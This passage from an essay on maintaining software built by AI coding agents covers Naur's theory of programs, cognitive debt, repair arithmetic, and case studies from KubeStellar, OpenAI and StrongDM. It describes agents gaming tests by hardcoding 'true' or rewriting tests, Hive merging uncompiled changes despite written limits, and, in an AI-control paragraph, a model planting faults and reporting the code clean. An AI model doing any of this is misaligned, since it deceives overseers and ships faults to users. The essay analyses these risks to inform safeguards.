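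Naur wrote that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. The program may still run and produce useful results, so its death becomes visible only when nobody can intelligently make a requested change. He called it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documentation alone, and advised a new team to throw away the code and solve the problem from scratch.

By this definition Carlini's compiler was never alive, since no person ever had its theory. Yet Regehr had a different model fix bugs in it without studying the code himself. A dead program can evidently improve if there is a reliable way to tell which outputs are wrong. But several of the fixes patched one optimisation case by case, the kind of patching Naur described. Naur's own evidence comes from two cases he had seen or heard about first-hand.

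In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey applies Naur's idea to teams that use AI and separates three problems. Technical debt is in the code. Cognitive debt is the gradual loss of a team's shared understanding of how the system works and can be changed. Intent debt is the absence of written goals, constraints and reasons. A team with clean code can still have the other two.

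The shop has intent debt because nobody wrote down why prices are in cents. An agent can see from the code that they are, but it can't tell whether a programmer chose this or made a mistake. Storey advises teams to record the reasons for a decision when they make it, because recovering them later can be impossible.

The main example in a blog post by Storey (2026) is a team of students who were building a software product. By the seventh or eighth week, they could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, nobody could explain certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. She thinks this was the bigger problem but acknowledges that the code may have been messy too, so we can't tell from this example how much each contributed.

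Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested how well individuals understood their own code in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. Their 35 participants, from students to professional developers, wrote one short piece of Java code alone and another with an AI chat. The researchers then planted faults in both. On average, participants found 11% more of the faults in the code they had written alone, and took 20% less time. Those who relied heavily on the chat and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

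These differences are modest, but each task involved only one method, and participants looked for the faults soon after writing the code. A developer who lets agents work alone overnight has much less to remember. Oertel and colleagues also describe an experiment by Balepur and others that comes closer to this situation. Students who built a website with a coding agent scored substantially lower on questions about their own code than students who used a chatbot.

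In a follow-up post, Storey (2026) argues that AI makes it easy to add structure faster than even a disciplined team can absorb it. She is responding to developers who see nothing new in cognitive debt and say that clear specifications, thorough reviews and good documentation would prevent it. She agrees with them in principle. Naur's compiler decayed without AI, but that took about ten years.

### Whether slowness protected human teams

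Zechner argues that human slowness used to limit the damage. A person can't write 20,000 lines in a few hours, so needless functions and duplicated code accumulate slowly, and the people who find them painful to work with eventually clean them up. Agents remove both limits. They repeat a mistake until someone notices it and writes an instruction against it, and a developer who no longer reads the code notices only when a new feature proves impossible or a release deletes users' data.

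He believes that two people with agents can create as much complexity in weeks as a large company does in years. He describes his evidence as anecdotal.

The revert model supports his point about speed, but mainly for faults that are found late. Suppose customers take ten days to notice that an invoice is wrong. At five merges a day, 50 later changes may depend on the fault, and at 50 a day, 500 may. A clean revert is practically impossible after 500 changes if each has a 2% chance of preventing it. But a test that fails within minutes catches a fault after very few changes at either speed. Merging slowly therefore protected teams mainly from faults that tests missed and people found later, and agents can't make customers notice those faults sooner.

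The argument about pain is weaker. Zechner himself says human teams in large companies end up with the same kind of code, because so many people share the pain that no individual has enough reason to act.

### Can agents get a team out of trouble?

If agents can write code easily, they may also be able to explain, repair or rewrite it easily. A team would then need to understand much less of its own system.

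Repair has worked in several of the cases, including Cursor's browser. Whether it works in general depends on how often a repair causes a new fault. Angel points out in *Superhuman AI coding still makes software worse* that an agent can be more careful than a person and still produce more bugs. If 10% of a person's changes and 5% of an agent's are faulty, but the agent makes ten times as many changes, the agent introduces five times as many faults. Agents can repair these faults, but some of the repairs will also be faulty.

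If each repair causes *r* new faults on average, then removing one fault completely takes

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*) repairs

Angel cites a survey in which 5% to more than 30% of human teams' changes were defective. If each repair introduces an average of *r* = 0.3 new faults, clearing each original fault takes about 1.4 repairs, which agents could easily handle. At 0.9 it takes ten, and at 1 or above the repairs never end. Angel expects automatic repair loops to stop converging eventually but gives no data. In Carlini's last attempts to improve his compiler, fixes frequently broke something else, which suggests that *r* can become high.

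It might rise as code grows because, according to Zechner, an agent has to find all the relevant code before changing something, and its search misses more of that code in a larger codebase. If an agent corrects the price format in two places and overlooks a third, it has fixed one fault and created another. The formula also assumes that every new fault is found, so its results are too optimistic when tests and people miss some.

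Explanations from agents are useful when somebody can check them. A developer can ask which functions would go wrong if `price()` returned euros again, then make that change in a copy of the code to test the answer. An agent's answer about what the code was intended to do is harder to check if nobody recorded the intention. An agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, and he found out that this was wrong only because he tried it anyway.

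Storey sees some value in using AI to help explain things, and reports that developers already use it to keep track of dependencies. But she warns against letting it write all the documentation, because a team may then mistake the documents for its own understanding. People also need some knowledge to ask useful questions. In a talk that Willison quotes, Geoffrey Litt argued that people who lack the concepts behind a project can participate in it only to a limited extent.

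The case for rewriting is stronger than it was in 1985, when Naur already preferred starting over to reviving a dead program. Agents have since ported Bun to Rust, and Willison talked to someone whose company had just used agents to rewrite its ageing iPhone and Android apps. But Bun's team had people who knew what the program was supposed to do.

Without such people, nobody can say which parts of the old behaviour are intended. If an agent copies everything in the shop's software, it will also copy the fault that causes the wrong invoices, but if it removes whatever looks odd, it may remove the rule that subtracts 500 for a €5 voucher.

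Naur also favored starting afresh so that the new programmers would form their own theory while they solved the problem. If agents solve it instead, the team gets new code that it understands no better than the old. Storey proposes a smaller step, in which a team has an agent reimplement a single feature with different tests or a different design so that people can learn how it works. She doesn't report a trial of this.

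### If only agents can repair the code

A team that relies entirely on agents to recover a codebase has to trust them to find the faults, report them accurately and repair them as asked. People who can't follow the code can judge a repair only by the agent's report and by what the program visibly does. Faults that don't show up in either may stay in the code for years.

Faults in agents' code seem to persist. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) summarises several studies of public projects. One found no record of human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests. In another, 22.7% of the problems that agents had introduced were still in the newest version, even though an automatic code checker can detect them. Rahman and Shihab found that developers modify agent-written code less often than human code. Less visible faults in code that people rarely open would probably last even longer.

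In a statement Willison quotes, Anthropic's Boris Cherny wants production code written by Claude to meet a higher standard than human code. He says that without the company's safeguards, which include many tests, automated reviews and automated refactoring, "you can end up with a mess that is hard to maintain". Claude runs several of these safeguards, such as a daily search for inputs that make the software fail.

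Repeated checks by one model probably miss the same kinds of faults, as with Bun's two reviewers. In a codebase with 1,000 faults, for example, 30 might be of a kind that the model never recognises. If each pass finds half of what remains of the other 970, about 30 of those are left after five passes and about one after ten. By then, almost all the remaining faults are ones the model can't recognise. To find them, the team needs a different kind of check, such as another model, a person or a comparison with an independent program like the one Carlini used for the kernel.

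A deliberate fault would be harder to find than any of these. An attacker could plant one by manipulating the text an agent reads, or a model might plant one because its training gave it aims its developers didn't intend. There is no mention of deliberate faults in the accounts of Cursor's browser, Carlini's compiler and Bun. But researchers in AI control, a branch of AI safety, design their checks on the assumption that a model may be working against them. On that assumption, no model should be the only reviewer of its own repairs, because it could leave in place a fault it had planted and report that the code is clean.

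A team that suspected one of its agents would first want to know what that agent had changed. Git could list the commits if the agent had signed them, but somebody would still have to read them. If nobody could, the team would have to restore a version from before the agent started work. For a codebase with Bun's history, that would be the Zig release from May.

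## Limits that projects set on their agents

Restoring and reverting both get harder as changes accumulate, so projects need to set limits on agents before anything goes wrong. The table compares the main limits, using evidence from the cases so far.

| Limit | Failure it prevents | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on agents or open changes | long review queues, clashing changes | less work at once | CooperBench success fell from 69% with two agents to 30% with four |
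| Assigned areas of code | two agents editing the same lines | someone has to divide the work | few conflicts in Cursor's browser, over 70,000 with the same harness in July |
| Small changes | changes too long to read | more changes to test and merge | 10% conflicted at 2 lines, nearly 30% at 25 |
| Restricted commands | lost work, deleted data | people have to run those commands | Bun reported no more collisions after its ban on some Git commands |
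| Merge gates | broken code on main | waiting, and good changes blocked by unreliable tests | without one, none of 100 Cursor commits compiled cleanly |
| Tagged known-good versions | a long search for a working version | regular builds and tests | Lin suggested it but reported no trial |
| Scheduled removal of duplicates | several versions of one feature | some "duplicates" differ for a reason | Carlini used an agent for it but gave no counts |
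| Human approval by risk | serious faults in unread changes | reviewers' time | no direct test |
| Rules for stopping | an agent repeating a failed fix | unfinished tasks | practitioners' advice |

Researchers have rarely tested these limits individually. Even in CooperBench, each added agent had an extra feature to build, which accounts for part of the result.

### Fewer agents and smaller changes

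Osmani advises developers to run three to five agents, a range based on his own judgement, and never more than they can meaningfully review. A cap on open changes limits the review queue more directly. The five reviewers described earlier could read 30 changes a day while their agents opened 50. If the harness gives agents new work only when fewer than 30 changes are open, a change waits about a day at most, and the agents are idle about 40% of the time. Idle agents use no tokens, so the main drawback is delayed work.

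A limit of 50 lines per change would mostly save reading time. It would do little to prevent conflicts, because in Ogenrwot and Businge's data the conflict rate had nearly levelled off by 25 lines. It also wouldn't stop the shop's switch to cents, which may have needed only a few lines.

Osmani limits agents that get stuck to eight attempts. Before each retry, the agent has to write down what failed, what would fix it and whether it is repeating itself. He reports that these questions substantially reduce the number of stuck agents, but gives no figures. If an agent fails three times on the same error, he stops it and gives the task to a fresh agent. He also sets a token budget, such as 280,000 for an agent working on the server side, and pauses the agent when it has used 85% of it.

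Bun banned some Git commands through an instruction in a prompt, which an agent can fail to follow. A harness can block those commands, and account permissions can prevent an agent from deleting a database. At KubeStellar Console, written rules that weren't enforced caused problems.

### KubeStellar Console

Anderson, a researcher at IBM, maintains KubeStellar Console, an open-source dashboard for Kubernetes, which runs programs across many servers. He started the project in December 2025 with no human team (Anderson, 2026, *The AI Codebase Maturity Model*). In an article published by CNCF, the foundation that hosts the project, he writes that he ran two coding agents in parallel terminal sessions. They finished work in two hours that he would have planned three days for, and they produced code faster than he could read it.

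After two weeks, builds began to break in ways that were hard to trace. The agents overwrote design decisions from the day before and edited files he hadn't pointed them to. Fixing one thing broke three others. He soon spent more time reverting changes than reviewing them, and decided to stop working this way.

One developer wrote down the corrections he kept making to his agents' work. One guide covered about 90% of his reasons for rejecting their pull requests, and he found that the agents stopped repeating those mistakes. Research from ETH Zurich that Osmani cites found a smaller benefit. Instruction files written by developers improved agents' success by about 4%, while files written by a language model lowered it by about 3% and raised costs by more than 20%.

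Over the next four weeks he added 32 nightly test suites and raised coverage to 91%. One test of the dashboard's drag-and-drop feature passed only about 85% of the time because of a timing problem in CI, so it blocked good changes at random. He spent three days fixing it. Much rarer failures can cause the same problem in a large suite. If 1,000 independent tests each pass 99.9% of the time on correct code, the whole suite passes only 37% of the time.

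He also began to record how often pull requests in each category were merged, and a script shifted the agents' work towards the categories with higher merge rates. Accessibility changes had an acceptance rate of 62%, so the agents did more of them. In a category called "operator", 11 pull requests were merged and 129 closed, so the script stopped that work. A weekly analysis of merged pull requests also led to advice to keep changes under 50 lines.

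### What the 81% measures

By 8 April, after 82 days of records, the project had merged 2,765 pull requests and closed 632 without merging them. Anderson calculates the acceptance rate from these two numbers:

2,765 ÷ (2,765 + 632) = 81.4%

The 81% merge rate covers every pull request, whoever opened it, so it isn't a typical success rate for an agent. The project merged only 319 of the 812 pull requests that GitHub Copilot opened, or 39%. If all 812 were closed by then, the merge rate for the other pull requests was about 95%.

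"Accepted" means only that the project merged the change, not that the code was correct, that anyone read it, or that it needed no later repair. The acceptance rate can also rise without the code improving, because the script stops proposing work that tends to be rejected. If the 140 operator pull requests all fall within the 82 days, leaving them out would raise the rate to 84.6%.

The project merged almost 34 pull requests a day. At ten minutes each, reading them would have taken one person more than five and a half hours a day. In March, KubeStellar (2026) stated that a human maintainer had approved each of more than 90 recently merged pull requests. On 13 April, however, the security tool OpenSSF Scorecard found no approving review for any of the 30 changes it sampled, according to ecosyste.ms (2026). The two samples may not overlap, and a maintainer can read a change and merge it without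 recording an approval.

The same scan checked 28 merged pull requests and found that CI had tested all of them, but it found no test that a change had to pass before being merged into main.

### Three merges an hour, on paper

Anderson next built Hive, a system in which several agents find problems, fix them and merge the fixes without human approval. In its first week, Hive merged more than 20 pull requests and caused no incidents in production. He acknowledged that a week was too short to judge the system.

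KubeStellar's main branch broke 19 times in 12 hours on 12 June 2026. *Strategic Finding* (2026), a report by one of the project's agents, attributes every break to a pull request from Hive. Agents merged changes without checking that they compiled. When the build broke, another part of the system opened an issue, and an agent merged a fix that often broke the build again. Main changed so quickly that one of Anderson's own pull requests waited all day.

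Hive already had a rule to abandon an issue after three failed attempts. It probably didn't help because each break opened a new issue, so the count restarted. A rule that counted broken builds on main would have detected the loop.

The report proposed requiring a successful build before every merge, pausing Hive's merges while main was broken, and capping the number per hour. The cap would have been the weakest of the three, because even at three merges an hour, Hive could have merged 36 changes in those 12 hours, more than enough to include 19 bad ones. A pause needs an exception for the fix, or a person to merge it, and the fix may be faulty too. A required build would have stopped every change that didn't compile.

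Two changes can each compile alone and still break the build together, so the second must be tested again after the first is merged. If a test run takes ten minutes and changes go through one at a time, at most six can merge into main each hour. That would be enough for KubeStellar's 34 a day, but at Cursor's peak of 1,000 commits an hour the queue would keep growing, much as it did behind the integrator that Cursor removed.

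On 13 June the project merged a change that was supposed to stop the loop. Less than three hours later, Hive merged four pull requests in about two and a half minutes, and four new build breaks followed. The agent's follow-up report, also titled *Strategic Finding* (KubeStellar, 2026), explains that the new limits were only text in policy files. One file set a maximum of three merges an hour, but GitHub doesn't enforce limits written in such files. An administrator had to switch on the required checks in GitHub's settings.

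An AI agent wrote both reports, so its diagnosis needs checking, but other records support it. The Scorecard scan had found no required checks two months earlier. A log from KubeStellar (2026) also shows that Hive had merged one of its own pull requests early on 13 June with 38 of 41 checks passed, though the other three may have been optional or skipped.

The 19 breaks show that 91% coverage offers little protection if a change can be merged before it compiles. A computer could have enforced the missing check, so the breaks aren't evidence that agents need a person to approve every merge.

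### OpenAI's million lines

A team at OpenAI believes people should spend their time on automatic checks and leave most reviewing to agents. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product for which Codex wrote all the code, tests and documentation. The team began with an empty repository in late August 2025. Five months later the repository had about a million lines, and the team, which had grown from three engineers to seven, had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI have used the product. Lopopolo estimates that writing it by hand would have taken ten times as long.

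Agents do almost all of the pull request reviews, which are optional for engineers, and there are few merge gates. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can follow, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that this approach would be irresponsible in a team with low output.

Pull requests averaged about 670 lines. Each engineer had about 3.5 a day, or over 2,300 lines. At ten seconds a line, reading them would take six and a half hours, leaving little time for other work.

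The team enforces the structure of the code instead. Each area of the product has fixed layers, from data types to the user interface, and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. In the shop, the invoice page could use the price calculation, but not the reverse. Automatic checks reject code that breaks the rule, and their error messages include instructions for the agent to fix it.

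This limits how far the effects of a change can spread. It would not have caught the shop's wrong invoices, because the invoice page is allowed to call `price()`, but separate data types for euros and cents could have caught them.

The team tried putting all its instructions into one large file, but agents missed important rules and the file went out of date. The team now uses a file of about 100 lines to point agents to more detailed documents. An agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code.

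Duplicates and other poor code still accumulated, because Codex copies the patterns it finds. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up. They couldn't keep pace, so they wrote down rules such as "use shared helper functions instead of writing new ones". Background agents now regularly search for violations and open small pull requests to fix them. Most of these pull requests take less than a minute to review, which may be too little time to find out why somebody kept two similar functions separate.

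When a test fails at random, teams often rerun it instead of blocking the change. This saves time but can let real faults through. For example, if a fault makes a test fail half the time and one pass in three attempts is enough, the faulty change gets through 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³).

*Harness Engineering* (Böckeler, 2026) is the main outside assessment and is based on OpenAI's post. Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, points out that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. She finds the measures for keeping the code orderly interesting but says the post doesn't explain how the team verifies that the product does what it should. Lopopolo does describe agents that run the application, reproduce a reported bug and record a video of the fix, but he doesn't report how often the fixes are wrong.

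She also notes that building the harness took five months and doubts that adding one to an older, less orderly codebase would always be worth the effort. Lopopolo himself writes that nobody yet knows whether the design of such a codebase will stay coherent over several years.

### StrongDM's ban on human review

A team at StrongDM, a security software company, has a stricter rule, which McCarthy (2026) states in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* as "Code must not be reviewed by humans". The team also bars people from writing code. McCarthy, the company's technology chief, started the team with two colleagues in July 2025.

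Ordinary tests turned out to be too easy to cheat. An agent could make a function always return "true", which passes a narrow test without doing the work. It could also rewrite any test stored with the code. The team therefore writes scenarios, which describe what a user does from beginning to end, and often stores them outside the codebase. An AI model then judges whether the software would satisfy the user. The team's measure is:

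satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all observed runs

An average like this can hide a serious fault. Suppose the team runs 20 scenarios 50 times each. Nineteen always succeed, but the one that tests whether a former employee loses access to company files fails 30 times. Satisfaction is 970/1,000, or 97%, even though former employees keep their access in 60% of that scenario's runs. A team would need a separate threshold for scenarios like this one.

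Agents at StrongDM built imitations of Okta, Slack, Jira and three Google services so that the team could run thousands of test scenarios an hour and try out failures that would be dangerous on the real services. But if an agent misunderstands how Okta works, it may build the same mistake into both the product and the imitation, and the test will pass. The team reduces this risk by checking the imitations against widely used software libraries written for the real services, according to a team member quoted in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026).

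Willison visited the team in October 2025 and saw working demonstrations. He compares the hidden scenarios to testing by an outside quality team, which is expensive but effective. The company has also published the code for one of its programs, about 32,000 lines. This is better outside evidence than there is for OpenAI's product, but a demonstration can't show how many faults reach customers, and neither McCarthy nor Willison gives a figure.

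Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that responsibility is hard to trace because no human reviewed the code, wrote the test or built the replica behind a given result. StrongDM says that people define what the system should do and which scenarios it must handle, so they have a larger role in testing than the objection suggests. But if the software gives a stranger access to a company's files, there may be nobody who can explain the faulty code.

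The method is also expensive. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on tokens for each engineer, which Willison puts at $20,000 a month. Assuming human review costs $100 an hour, $1,000 would pay for ten hours of it a day, although the spending on tokens also covers writing the code.

McCarthy and Lopopolo have a reasonable argument against relying on reviewers. Human review is often shallow, and at the company that He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all pull requests without comment. An automatic rule applies to every change. Hidden scenarios also test the running program, which a reviewer who only reads the changed lines doesn't do. But people have to choose the rules and scenarios, and these won't catch a fault that nobody thought of.

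### Sixty changes and 240 minutes

Most teams will want people to read some of the changes. Suppose 20 agents make a total of 60 changes a day, each change takes 30 minutes to read, and the reviewers have a total of 240 minutes a day. Reading everything would take 1,800 minutes, so the team sorts the changes by risk. Reviewers read every high-risk change and a random fifth of the medium-risk ones, and the rest get only automatic checks.

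| Risk | Changes | Read by a person | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 5 | 150 |
| Medium | 15 | 3 | 90 |
| Low | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 8 | 240 |

Nobody reads the other 52 changes, so only the automatic checks can catch their faults. If 10% of these changes are faulty and the checks catch 80% of the faults, about one fault a day gets through (52 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.04). After 20 working days, the code contains about 21 of them. Tests that catch 90% would halve that number. Reviewers could also halve it by reading 26 of the 52 changes and catching every fault in them, but that would take another 13 hours a day.

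Reviewing the medium-risk sample catches few faults, since four out of five medium-risk changes go unread. Its main use is to show how well the checks are working, but this takes time. If 5% of medium-risk changes still contain a fault after the checks, the chance that the day's three samples contain none is 86% (0.95³). Over 20 days, the reviewers read 60 medium-risk changes and the team merges another 240 unread. The chance that none of the 60 contains a fault is about 5%.

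Tests won't catch a dangerous change if nobody thought to test for the problem it causes, so the sorting has to catch it first. If 2% of the 40 changes labelled low-risk each day are actually high-risk, 16 high-risk changes go unread in 20 days. Because the team reads no low-risk changes, it may not learn about the mislabelled ones until a customer complains. It could drop one of the three medium-risk reviews and spend the 30 minutes looking briefly at six random low-risk changes instead. Five minutes each is too short to find most bugs, but long enough to notice that a change labelled low-risk affects payments.

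The team should sort changes by whether the code can affect money, stored data, access rights, or functions that much other code uses. The size of a change is a poor basis for sorting, as `price()` shows, and so is the tool that wrote it, which was the basis of the sign-off rule reported at Amazon. Anderson's criteria for Hive include a list of high-risk parts of the code where a person must review changes, however confident the AI is. A fixed list is easy to enforce, but it covers `price()` only if someone adds it. The agent that wrote a change shouldn't choose its risk level, because the same misunderstanding that caused a fault could make the change look harmless to the agent.

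The same budget also limits the number of agents. If people had to spend 30 minutes reading each change, 240 minutes would cover eight changes, and three agents produce more than that. Reading only the high-risk changes, without sampling the rest, would raise the limit to 32 agents. With 40 agents, the high-risk changes alone would take 300 minutes a day.
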